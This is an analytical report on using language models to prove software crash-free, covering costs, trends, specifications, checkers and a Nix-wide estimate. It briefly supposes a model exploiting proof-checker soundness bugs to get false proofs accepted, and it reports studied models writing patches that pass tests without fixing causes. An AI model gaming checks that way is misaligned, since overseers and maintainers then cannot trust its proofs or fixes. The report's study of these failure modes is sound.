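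The projects also agree that proof assistants suit language models because their feedback helps the model find good proofs, as well as rejecting bad ones. Fang attributed the agent's success to the way Rocq displays what remains to be proved. Agarwal and colleagues tested the same idea by replacing Rocq's detailed error messages with a plain yes or no. With that change, none of the seven specifications succeeded in more than one run out of three. On a separate set of 189 small tasks in Lean, the number solved fell from 176 to 110.

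These projects also share weaknesses as evidence. The people who built each system generally also chose its target and reported the result. The targets all had unusually clear requirements. Signal's protocol has a published design and has been formally analyzed for years, a processor manual specifies exactly what every instruction does, and Agarwal and colleagues say they chose key-value stores partly because a complete formal specification already existed. A company's billing system has nothing comparable, and none of these projects shows what verifying one would cost.

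Few of the totals are complete. Agarwal and colleagues give the most detail, including repeated runs, failures and a price for each specification, but their $148 total leaves out the work of building the system. Nobody outside Anthropic and DeepMind knows the computing bill for their software projects, which are the two largest. DeepMind at least published its proofs, so others can check the theorems.

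The figures for human time in these comparisons are even weaker evidence. The nine to twelve months for Chapar come from an earlier project that started with less, and the five to six months for Move are an estimate for work that nobody did. A fair measurement would give experts and an AI system the same new program and specification and time both, but few people could have afforded to pay the experts at the old price of proofs.

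## The work that remains for people

Even without any proof work, people would still have to write specifications. The seL4 team spent half a person-year on its specifications and 11 person-years on the proofs about the kernel. If the proofs had taken no effort, that part of the project would have taken half a person-year instead of 11.5, all of it spent writing specifications. But the team already knew exactly what its kernel was for, designed it with verification in mind, chose the processor and controlled every change. People who want proofs about existing software rarely have any of those advantages.

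### Rules that nobody has written down

In *No Room for Bugs*, Hellerstein (2026) calls a rule universal if every program should follow it, such as memory safety, and arbitrary if it belongs to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". Crash freedom is universal, so the same wording worked for all 239 entry points. Someone who knows how the election works has to supply the rule about voters.

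Anthropic's December study of logic bugs gives an idea of how much it helps to know the rule. The researchers collected 21 logic bugs discovered between 2016 and 2026 in the database SQLite, the image library image-png and the compression programs zstd and Brotli. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 received the code from before the fix and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. A bug counted as found if one of these inputs made the old and fixed versions give different results. In some trials the researchers also told Claude which rule the code broke. The table shows how many of the 21 bugs each method found in three runs per bug.

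| Method | Rule withheld | Rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Code review: Claude reads the code and looks for mistakes | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proof: Claude argues that the code is correct, without a proof checker, and examines the places where the argument fails | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution: a tool follows the program with unknowns in place of input values | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing with Claude's help | 0 | 1 |

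The 13 bugs in the third row flatter the tool, because Claude found them while reading the code and the tool confirmed only two.

Stating the rule helped informal proof most. For 13 of the 21 bugs, Claude could find the bug by reasoning only after somebody had stated the rule. The difference between 8 and 11 in the other column could easily be chance. The trials probably exaggerate the benefit, though, because the code broke every rule Claude received. Someone writing a specification doesn't know which rules matter and has to write down all of them.

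Models may be learning to work out the rules for themselves. When reviewing code without being given the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs, Opus 4.5 found five, Mythos 5 found 11 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the improvement may come from memory, since Antipov (2026) notes in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* that newer models remember some of the old bugs. But a program also contains many clues to its purpose. In an earlier Anthropic project, an agent inferred properties from function names, comments and type annotations, then wrote tests for them.

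A wrongly inferred rule does more harm in a theorem than in a bug hunt. In a bug hunt it produces a false alarm, which a developer can dismiss after looking at the input and output, but in a theorem it may go unnoticed. For example, a model that went by the code alone could infer that the version of `lookup` ending with `return a[9 - i];` is meant to read the table backwards, and prove that it does. Keles makes the related point that people can review a bug report, but the definitions behind a theorem are hard for anyone to check.

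The study also found an example of what crash freedom misses. Linux can load small programs, called eBPF programs, into its kernel after a part of the kernel called the verifier checks that they are safe. Claude's informal proofs exposed more than a hundred cases in which the verifier's reasoning was wrong. In one from 2020, the verifier had correctly determined that a pointer was never zero, but it applied this fact to a comparison of only 32 bits. A 64-bit address such as 4,294,967,296 isn't zero, but its last 32 bits are. The verifier therefore allowed a dangerous memory read, which a local user could exploit to gain extra privileges. A theorem that the verifier never crashes could still have been true, because the verifier ran normally and gave the wrong answer.

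Better tools may not help much with this part of the work. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, points out that proving a program meets its specification doesn't show that the specification suits its purpose, which usually depends on something outside the computer. Keles adds that the closer software is to its users, the less there is to specify. The correct answer to a database query can be defined precisely, while a screen layout is judged by guidelines and taste.

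The best reply is that specifications are short. In the Signal project, people had to get only about one line in 250 right, and a team can spend a long time on each of those lines. Specifications also last longer than proofs, since a new version of a program often has the same purpose as the old one. Besides fuzz tests, many projects have other documents, such as standards and test suites, that could serve as specifications.

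Even when a specification is good, someone still has to explain to users what it omits. In February 2026, Symbolic Software (2026) published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company that markets its code as formally verified. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* replied that proofs remove whole classes of bugs from large parts of a codebase, so testers can concentrate on the rest. That is true, but testers can do this only if they know where the verified part ends. Cryspen has since begun revising its documentation to make that boundary clearer.

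### The machines people use

Anthropic proved its theorems about RISC-V binaries that include musl, a small C library. Leip quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically against glibc, a larger C library.

A proof about the RISC-V binary still tells an x86 user something, because both binaries come from the same source code. But the same source can be safe on one processor and unsafe on the other:

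```c
int width[256];                 /* one entry for each byte value */
int f(char c) { return width[c]; }
```

The C standard lets each platform decide whether a `char` can be negative. On RISC-V it can't be negative, so the byte 255 selects `width[255]`, the last entry in the table. On x86 the same byte means −1, so `f` reads the memory just before the table. The theorem that `f` reads only the table is therefore true of the RISC-V binary but false of the x86 one.

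The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 are trying to prove theorems about x86 binaries directly. They started in mid-September 2026 and took about six weeks to produce a first model of the processor and a proof about a complete program, which they published on 30 October.

Much of the difficulty comes from glibc. According to Leip, a simple C program on x86 with glibc executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before it reaches its own main function as one on RISC-V with musl. Part of the reason is that glibc contains several versions of common functions and picks the fastest one for the processor it finds. One such function is `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text:

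| `strcmp` | Instructions | Jumps | Return instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| musl on RISC-V | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| glibc on the x86 processor Zellic chose | 316 | 45 | 12 |

OpenNET's figures imply 33 lines of proof per instruction. At that rate, the musl version would need about 460 lines and the glibc version more than 10,000. On a different x86 processor, glibc might choose another version of the function, which would need its own proof.

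Zellic's theorem avoids that problem by assuming exactly the processor in the developers' own virtual machine. It also assumes that Linux grants every request for memory and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. It allows the program to crash during start-up but limits what the program may do before then. Anthropic's theorems are stronger on memory requests, because they hold whether or not the modelled Linux grants them. Leip describes the release as a research preview, and some of these assumptions may disappear as the project goes on.

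Zellic's program is also statically linked, so neither project covers the dynamic linking that most people use. If a dynamically linked program uses ten libraries and each exists in five versions, there are 5¹⁰ possible combinations, or nearly ten million, and a theorem about a whole binary covers only one. Fifty separate proofs, one for each version of each library, could cover them all. But each proof would need an exact specification of how the library must behave for any program that calls it. Fuzz tests don't supply these specifications, so covering dynamic linking means writing more of them.

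Neither project covers threads, and two of the bugs in Anthropic's December study show why this matters. Antipov reports that Apple blamed a race condition, an error that depends on the timing of events, for a macOS flaw that let any local user take full control of the computer. In Caliptra, an open-source security module for chips, an attacker could replace the firmware after the module checked it but before the module loaded it, so the result of the check was out of date when the module relied on it. A theorem that assumes nothing else is running can't rule out such errors. To cover threads, a machine model also has to describe when one processor core's writes become visible to another, and those rules differ between x86 and ARM.

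Hardware can also fail. Every proof relies on the assumption that memory returns what the program stored there, but a faulty chip may return something else. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of memory repeatedly until bits in neighbouring rows change. Error-correcting memory makes such changes less likely, but neither proofs about software nor tests can rule them out, so they are no reason to prefer tests to proofs.

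Most of the work on the x86 problem needs to be done only once, because everyone can share the result. Leip makes this argument about both the machine model and the checker. Nearly all personal computers, phones and servers use x86 or ARM, so a good model of each, together with reusable proofs about glibc's start-up, would serve a great many programs. Somebody still has to check that the model is right. The usual way is to run the same instructions on the model and on a real processor and compare the results, which a computer can do by itself.

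### Trust in the checker

In 2026 Stérin used Claude to find soundness bugs in Rocq and Lean, the proof assistants behind most of the results described so far. A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement, and one false statement is enough to prove anything. For example, if 0 = 1, multiplying both sides by *n* gives 0 = *n* for every number *n*, so a program that crashes five times can be proved to never crash.

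People tolerated soundness bugs in proof checkers for decades, because someone who writes a proof by hand usually understands why the theorem is true and would be suspicious of a proof that came too easily. A language model keeps trying until the checker accepts something, and it might find a soundness bug by accident or on purpose. Nobody would notice if it used the bug somewhere in 600,000 unread lines. Keles reports that people now discuss new Lean proofs with this possibility in mind, and that a tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate them.

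Once the developers of Rocq have fixed a soundness bug, anyone who has the proofs can check them again with the corrected version. If it accepts them all, none of them depended on that bug. Rechecking all 239 proofs would cost an estimated $6 to $60 in computer time.

Rechecking doesn't protect against undiscovered bugs. Lean's independent kernels give some protection, since a false proof would have to pass all of them, but they can't check proofs written in Rocq. Another precaution would be to ask the model for proofs about programs known to crash. If Rocq accepted one, either the checker or the specification would have to be wrong. DeepMind tested the specification in a similar way by restoring two bugs in Signal.

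A proof can also depend on unproved statements. Lean lets an author declare an axiom, which the kernel accepts without a proof, so a reader has to find out which axioms a theorem uses. The Ethereum Foundation catalogued the assumptions in a Lean verification of SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a RISC-V program ran correctly. Its review of the published code found assumptions ranging from the correctness of Lean's kernel to that of certain lookup tables. Software can list the axioms in seconds, but an expert has to judge whether they are reasonable, which takes far less time than reading the proofs.

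When the proof is about source code, the trusted base includes whatever turns that code into a running program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzzing a verified version of zlib revealed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the code that supports every compiled Lean program while it runs. The theorems about zlib were still true, but they did not cover the runtime.

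Claude found a similar gap in Rust, whose compiler is supposed to reject code that could use memory after freeing it. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-line program that uses freed memory but that the compiler accepts. The bug had been there since April 2019, and the compiler's maintainers count about 178 similar open issues. A proof about a binary doesn't depend on the compiler, and it has to deal with the runtime like any other code in the file.

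### A new proof for every release

Each theorem is about one particular binary, and even a harmless change to the source produces a different binary. Suppose `lookup` starts at address 1000 and its fifth instruction, which loads the number from the table, is at address 1016. If a developer adds one instruction to an earlier function, everything after it moves by four bytes. A proof that relies on the instruction at 1016 being a load then fails, because that address now holds an addition. The proof would still work if its addresses were relative to the start of `lookup`.

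A new compiler can cause more trouble because it may use different registers or reorder the instructions, and then the proof about each instruction needs revision. But the main facts are about the data. However a compiler arranges `lookup`, the position still has to be between 0 and 9 when the program reads the table. Finding such facts took most of the effort at seL4, and the changes that broke them required the most work. So repairing a proof should usually take much less work than writing the first one, especially if tools can regenerate the parts they originally wrote.

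Nobody seems to have measured how much cheaper this is for proofs of this size. If a library releases a new version every month and Claude has to start again each time, the earlier estimate of $440 to $1,760 in tokens per proof becomes about $5,300 to $21,100 a year for each entry point, or between $1.3 million and $5 million for all 239. If the old proof needs no changes, the only cost is running the checker, which is less than a dollar. The real cost must usually lie between these extremes, but they are too far apart to be much use in a budget.

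Outsiders could measure the cost of maintaining a proof by taking a library with a published proof and recording how many tokens a model uses to repair the proof after each of the library's next fifty changes. They would learn more about the long-term cost of verification from this than from the price of another 239 first proofs.

The time a new proof takes matters as well as its cost. OSS-Fuzz automatically tests new versions of a library as developers write them. If a new proof takes a week, users will sometimes have to choose between an older version with a proof and a newer one that fixes a bug the proof didn't cover, and most of them should install the newer one.

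### Patches that wait for a maintainer

The hundreds of bugs that Claude found while writing its proofs added to a long backlog. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's programme to find vulnerabilities in important software, says that progress now depends on how fast people can confirm, report and fix bugs, rather than on finding them. The table combines the update's figures for open-source software on 22 May with the totals in The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* (2026).

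| | All severities | High or critical |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude | 23,019 | 6,202 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 530 |
| Patched | 97 | 75 |

Maintainers had patched 6% of all reported bugs and 14% of the serious ones. These shares understate how well maintainers were coping, because many reports were only a few weeks old, the usual deadline is 90 days, and some projects fix bugs without announcing it. But serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and several maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

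More patches must have arrived since May, but on 2 November Anthropic lowered three totals on its public dashboard, including the number of bugs reported to maintainers, mainly because many of the reports duplicated its own earlier findings (Anthropic, 2026, dashboard notes). So some maintainers, already short of time, had received reports of the same bug from Anthropic more than once.

Companies that fix their own code can move faster. They used Claude to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after Anthropic released a tool for this. But even a company as rich as Microsoft is struggling to fix bugs fast enough, according to ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026).

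Some bug reports are not worth the time they take. In *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*, Keles (2026) describes filing more than 500 bug reports in a month and wondering whether bugs that billions of people had never run into were important. Proving crash freedom makes this problem worse, because a single harmless crash makes the theorem false. To finish the proof, a prover must fix even crashes that a maintainer might sensibly leave for later.

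Models can write the patches too, but people still have to review them. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious vulnerabilities under a range of conditions. A patch succeeded only if it closed every known way to exploit the bug and did not wrongly change what the program does. Both models had a low success rate. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable paths through the code, or added a check that passed the tests without fixing the cause. Sometimes they subtly changed the program's behaviour.

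A proof would help with some of these failures. If a patch left a crash reachable from the entry point, the proof would fail, so a maintainer could rely on Rocq for that part of the review. The maintainer would still need good tests and time to read the patch, because the proof would not reveal a change in behaviour.

Proofs could also reduce the number of reports in the long run. Once an entry point has a proof, no fuzzer will find another crash there within the proof's limits, and a maintainer can ignore any report of one. This benefit begins only after the patches are in place, and it lasts only while somebody keeps the proof up to date.

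After the maintainer has released a patch, users still have to install it. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* lists reasons why many don't. Regulators control software updates for medical devices, equipment from different manufacturers has to keep working together, and some operators would rather stay exposed to attack than switch a system off. Proofs about binaries are also harder to pass on to users, because most open-source projects publish source code and leave Linux distributions and other companies to compile it, each possibly with a different compiler or settings. For users to get the exact program that a theorem describes, a distributor would have to ship the verified binary or produce a new proof for its own binary.

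## Measured falls in cost, and the estimate for a whole software collection

Nix, a large collection of open-source packages, compiles most packages once and ships the same files to everyone, which a distributor must do for a proof about a binary to apply to every user's copy. Secondary reports on the library project say Theorem has estimated that proofs could cover 95% of the collection's machine code by the end of 2027, for about $134 million. That price depends on proofs becoming far cheaper by then. The same reports describe three measurements of falling costs, two for better models and one for sharing work between proofs.

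### Two models and 36 small tasks

In one comparison, Claude Opus 5 and the newer Opus 5.5 worked on 36 small verification tasks. Opus 5.5 needed about 40% fewer tokens to complete half of them.

Measuring the token budget needed for half the tasks avoids a problem with averages, because a task the model never finishes has no token count to average. Suppose an older model completes three of four tasks, using 1, 2 and 6 million tokens, but can never do the fourth. A newer model completes all four, using 0.9, 1.2, 5 and 40 million. The budget needed for half the tasks falls 40%, from 2 million to 1.2 million tokens. It would fall by the same amount if the newer model had also failed the fourth task, so the measure ignores progress on the hardest problems, and that progress matters a great deal for large programs.

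The sample of 36 tasks is also small. The number a model completes within a fixed budget would typically vary by about three between random sets of 36. Using the same tasks for both models removes some of this noise, but the true figure could easily be 30% or 50% rather than 40%. Small tasks may also be a poor guide to a proof that takes over 100 million tokens, where much of the cost probably comes from long detours that a better model would avoid.

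If token use halves every two months, it falls by 40% in about six and a half weeks. If it halves every six months, the same fall takes almost four and a half months. So this comparison fits a two-month halving only if the two models came out weeks apart, or if Opus 5.5 also works faster for each token it uses.

### Seven models in four months

Theorem tested seven models released from May to September 2026 and interpreted the results as verification speed doubling about every two months. At that rate, the last models would be about four times as fast as the first, released four months earlier.

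How well the trend predicts future gains depends on how closely the seven results follow it. Suppose the models came out at equal intervals and their speeds typically differed from the trend line by 25%. The 95% range for the doubling time would then be 1.4 to 3.8 months. Even that fairly narrow range would allow a gain of anywhere from 13-fold to 1,200-fold over the next fourteen months. If the typical difference were 50%, the range would be about one month to more than a year, and the fourteen-month gain could be anywhere from twofold to 8,000-fold.

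Turning the speed trend into a cost trend also requires assuming that an hour of a model's work keeps the same price. That assumption may be wrong, because a model that finishes in half the time by running on faster chips may use as many tokens as before, at the same price or a higher one.

Theorem's earlier work also shows that a comparison can depend heavily on what is counted. Theorem says that AI translated a whole textbook from Rocq to Lean 350 times faster than people would have, with two person-days of work instead of an estimated 2.75 person-years. The ratio leaves out the models' computing time, and nobody did the translation by hand to check the estimate of 2.75 person-years. Theorem sells software verification and, according to VentureBeat, has raised $6 million from investors, so it gains from optimistic forecasts. That is a reason to check the estimate for Nix, which rests on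 premises specific enough to test.

### Sharing proofs between unrelated libraries

A shared workspace, in which agents could use one another's finished proofs, cut token use by 17%. The reports list three libraries where agents reused proofs in this way: libcups (printing), freerdp (controlling another computer's desktop) and libzmq (passing messages between programs). The libraries do different jobs, but each statically linked binary has its own copy of the same runtime code, including the routines that start the program, manage memory and copy data.

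The entry point for `lookup` shows how this works. It calls the C function `memcpy` twice, to copy the first 4 bytes of the input and then the next 40. Instead of following the instructions of `memcpy` each time, the agents can prove one general fact about it:

> For all addresses *d* and *s* and every length *n*, if the *n* bytes from *s* are readable, the *n* bytes from *d* are writable, and the two ranges do not overlap, then `memcpy(d, s, n)` returns, the bytes from *d* equal those from *s*, and no other program data has changed.

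For each call, the proof then only has to show that the conditions hold. The second call reads up to 44 bytes from the start of the input, and the input has at least 44 bytes because the entry point stops on anything shorter. The same fact about `memcpy` can be reused for libcups, freerdp and libzmq if their copies of `memcpy` have the same instructions and the proof measures addresses from the start of the function.

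Proofs about memory management are harder to share than proofs about `memcpy`, which keeps no records between calls. The function that allocates memory must record which parts are free, and those records differ from program to program. The shared proof must therefore cover every state the records can be in, and each program's proof must show that the program never damages them.

The 17% saving is much smaller than the share of lines about common code, which would be about three quarters of the 180 million if every proof had as many lines about common code as cJSON's does. One reason is that tools generated more than half of the lines using few tokens, so removing those lines saves few tokens. An agent also has to find a shared proof, read it and show that its conditions hold.

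The saving should grow with the number of libraries, up to a limit. If a fraction *f* of the tokens goes into common code, proving that code once for *n* libraries saves *f*(1 − 1/*n*) of the tokens. A 17% saving with three libraries would imply that *f* is about 25%, so even a thousand libraries would save at most about a quarter. If the same 17% came from a test with more libraries, the limit would be closer to 17%.

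If the savings from sharing and from the newer model are independent, Opus 5.5 with a shared workspace would need about half as many tokens as Opus 5 without one (0.60 × 0.83 ≈ 0.50).

### The premises of the Nix estimate

Theorem's first premise is that 9 MB of shared libraries underlie two thirds of the machine code in Nix. This makes sense if a library is counted again for every package that uses it. It can't mean two thirds of the distinct code, because the whole collection would then be only 13.5 MB, much less than a single web browser. Suppose three packages each have 1 MB of their own code and all use the same 4 MB library. They contain 7 MB of distinct code, but counting the library once for each package brings the total to 15 MB. The library accounts for 12 MB of that, so proofs about 4 MB of code would cover 80% of the total.

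Theorem estimates that verifying the encryption library OpenSSL would cost about $220,000 today. Nearly 16,000 Nix packages depend on OpenSSL, so the cost comes to about $14 per dependent package.

The October project provides a rough check on Theorem's $220,000 figure for OpenSSL. OpenNET's typical binary of 18,000 instructions is 72 KB, and its proof cost an estimated $440 to $1,760 in tokens, or about $3,500 at the rate of the Fermat proof. OpenSSL's compiled libraries take up about 5 MB on an ordinary Linux computer, roughly 70 times the size of that binary. If cost rises in proportion to size, proving OpenSSL would cost between $31,000 and $240,000, which puts Theorem's figure near the top of the range.

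But the seL4 proofs grew with the square of the size of what they proved. If that held here, a program 70 times as large would take almost 5,000 times the work, and OpenSSL would cost $2 million to $8.5 million. The true figure depends on how well agents can divide the library into parts with separate proofs. OpenSSL should be easier to divide than a kernel because its encryption routines mostly don't depend on one another. Even $8.5 million would be far below the old price. At the $127 per line that the seL4 team forecast for a repeat project, half a million lines of C, roughly the size of OpenSSL, would cost over $60 million, though that price covers proof of a stronger property.

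At Theorem's price for OpenSSL, verifying all 9 MB of shared libraries would cost about $400,000 today, without assuming better models. By Theorem's count, those libraries cover two thirds of the code. Raising coverage to 95% would account for almost all of the estimated $134 million, even at the much lower prices expected in late 2027, because the remaining code is spread over thousands of packages that share little with one another.

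### Carrying four months forward to fourteen

Late October 2026 to the end of 2027 is fourteen months, three and a half times as long as the period over which Theorem measured the trend. Doubling every two months would give seven doublings, or a factor of 128. Doubling every four months would give a factor of about 11, and every six months about 5.

The effect on the bill depends on when the work is done. If all of it is done at late-2027 prices, $134 million buys work that would cost about $17 billion today, 128 times as much. If the spending is spread evenly over the fourteen months, most of the work still happens near the end, but $134 million buys only about $3.5 billion worth at today's prices. The table shows the cost of the work under slower trends in each case.

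| Speed doubles every | Gain in 14 months | Cost if all work waits until the end | Cost with even spending | Date of a 128-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 128 | $134 million | $134 million | End of 2027 |
| 4 months | 11 | $1.5 billion | $0.8 billion | Early 2029 |
| 6 months | 5 | $3.4 billion | $1.4 billion | Spring 2030 |
| No further gain | 1 | $17 billion | $3.5 billion | Never |

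The final column suggests a more charitable reading of the forecast, in which a large fall in price is much more certain than its date. If models improve half or a third as fast as Theorem expects, somebody could still get the proofs for $134 million by waiting until 2029 or 2030.

Progress is likely to continue, because a proof checker can grade any number of practice problems without human help. A developer can train a model on millions of statements and use Rocq to check which proofs are valid. Few other kinds of work offer such inexpensive and reliable feedback.

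However, the cost of checking proofs doesn't necessarily fall when models improve. Checking a proof in Rocq a hundred times while an agent works on it costs between $2.50 and $25 in computer time. After seven halvings, the tokens for a typical proof would cost between $3 and $14, so the checking could cost more than the tokens. The total cost would then have fallen much less than 128-fold, unless the proofs also became shorter or quicker to check.

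### The property, the platform and the people

Theorem's prices presumably come from proofs like those in the October project, which show that particular fuzz tests don't crash on a modelled RISC-V processor. Such proofs don't justify dividing the cost of verifying OpenSSL by 16,000 packages, because the packages call it in thousands of other ways. For all of them to benefit from one proof, it must cover every permitted sequence of calls, and each package needs its own proof that it makes only permitted calls. Nobody has published a price for a proof that general about a library of this size.

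With Nix, a prover need not consider millions of possible combinations of library versions. The recipe for each package in the collection records the exact builds of the libraries it uses, so there is only one combination per package.

The processor is a bigger problem. Nix supplies ready-made binaries mainly for x86 and ARM. OpenSSL also includes hand-written machine code for particular processors, to make encryption faster. On x86, it therefore runs instructions that are absent from the RISC-V version and come from different source code, so a RISC-V proof does not cover them. Leip writes that the Zellic and V12 project has aimed from the start for a reusable workflow for x86 and glibc, which an estimate for Nix would need. If x86 made each proof ten times as expensive, reaching any given price would take less than seven months longer on Theorem's trend, but twenty months longer if speed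 doubles only every six months.

Covering 95% of the code could also leave far more than 5% of programs unsafe. If a program has 20 parts and each independently has a 95% chance of being covered, the chance that all 20 are covered is 36%. The parts share the same memory, so an attacker who exploits a bug in one unproved part can usually overwrite the data of the others. The number of fully covered programs depends on whether the missing 5% is concentrated in a few packages or spread over many.

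The October project also took about one person-year of labour for 239 proofs, or $580 per proof at seL4's rate of pay. At Theorem's price for OpenSSL, tokens for a binary of typical size would cost about $3,200, so labour would add a little under a fifth. Faster models do not automatically reduce the labour cost. If the work for Nix took as much labour per proof as the October project did, that labour would cost between $0.6 billion and $3 billion, several times Theorem's total. The real figure should be much lower, because much of the labour in October presumably went into tools and methods that need building only once. But the cost of labour would have to fall about as fast as the price of tokens for the $134 million to cover everything.

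Repairing the bugs would take additional time. Claude found at least 200 in 123 libraries. At the same rate, the 16,000 packages that depend on OpenSSL would contain about 26,000. If a maintainer needs one working day to confirm a bug, review the patch and release it, the repairs would take 118 person-years and cost about $16 million. This is affordable next to $134 million, but many maintainers are volunteers, and 26,000 bugs is 16 times the number that Anthropic had reported to maintainers by May. Writing specifications for each package and keeping the proofs up to date would add further work.

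### How much cybercrime proofs could prevent

The secondary reports compare the $134 million with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), from the research organisation GovAI, reaches that estimate by adding about $200 billion lost by individuals, about $200 billion that businesses lose or spend as a result of attacks, and $100 billion spent on defence.

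The first amount comes from a survey of people in the United States and the second from a British government survey of businesses, both scaled up to the whole world. The third comes from figures on security spending. The 90% interval is wide, from $100 billion to $1 trillion, but the 27 earlier estimates the researchers reviewed range from tens of billions to tens of trillions. They wanted a baseline for judging how much harm AI might add, and did not estimate how much of the total better software could prevent.

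$134 million is 0.027% of the $500 billion that cybercrime costs each year, or about two and a half hours' worth. The proofs would pay for themselves in a year if they prevented that share of the losses. They could not prevent all of the losses, because a large part is fraud. When a swindler persuades somebody to transfer their savings, every program involved may work as intended. Software flaws do contribute to some fraud. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that criminals often use personal data from earlier break-ins.

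Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* attributes about 80% of one year's cryptocurrency losses to causes such as stolen keys and deception, which no proof about code would address. Nethermind works in formal verification, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate that share. The remaining 20% may be higher than the equivalent share for ordinary businesses, because a flaw in a cryptocurrency program often lets a thief take the money directly.

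Nobody has measured the share of worldwide losses that crash-freedom proofs could prevent, but the factors it depends on are roughly clear. In the table below, the percentages after the first row are guesses.

| | Generous | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Business losses and response costs | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| Share that begins with a software flaw | 20% | 10% |
| Share of those flaws that crash freedom rules out | 50% | 20% |
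| Share in code that has a proof and that victims have installed | 50% | 10% |
| Losses prevented in a year | $10 billion | $0.4 billion |

The results are 2% and 0.08% of the $500 billion, or $10 billion and $400 million. Even the cautious figure is about three times Theorem's $134 million. It is much less than the $1.5 billion or $3.4 billion that the work would cost by the end of 2027 if progress were slower, but the benefit would continue in later years for as long as somebody paid to maintain the proofs. If total losses are at the bottom of GovAI's interval, all the benefits fall to a fifth, and the cautious figure becomes $80 million, which would not cover Theorem's $134 million in the first year.

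The table omits some effects. Attackers who can't use one flaw will look for another or go back to deceiving people, so part of the saving would disappear. On the other hand, GovAI's total leaves out lost business, stolen trade secrets and accidents. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike made a Windows program read past the end of an array, which stopped millions of computers and cost the largest American companies about $5 billion. Crash freedom rules out such errors, but the program was not open source, so proofs about Nix would not have covered it.

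The last guess in the table, about what victims have installed, may be the hardest to improve. Lukosiute and colleagues cite a high estimate of $10 billion in damage from WannaCry, a program that spread through Windows computers in May 2017 and locked their owners' files. It exploited a memory error that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. The victims had not installed the fix, so a proof about the repaired version would not have helped them.

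All this favours starting with the 9 MB of shared libraries. Even if x86 processors and stronger specifications made them ten times as expensive to verify as Theorem's prices imply, they would cost $4 million, which is 1% of the cautious estimate of one year's savings. A team that ran out of money halfway would still have something useful, because a formal model can guide fuzzing and regression tests before any proof is finished, as Tolmach and Klaus note. astrangeattractor suggests a similar order to people who fund security work. In that view, the safer investment is to verify widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, with a definite plan for getting people to adopt them, while verifying programs of more than a million lines is a gamble on much better AI. OpenSSL, at roughly half a million lines, falls between the two.
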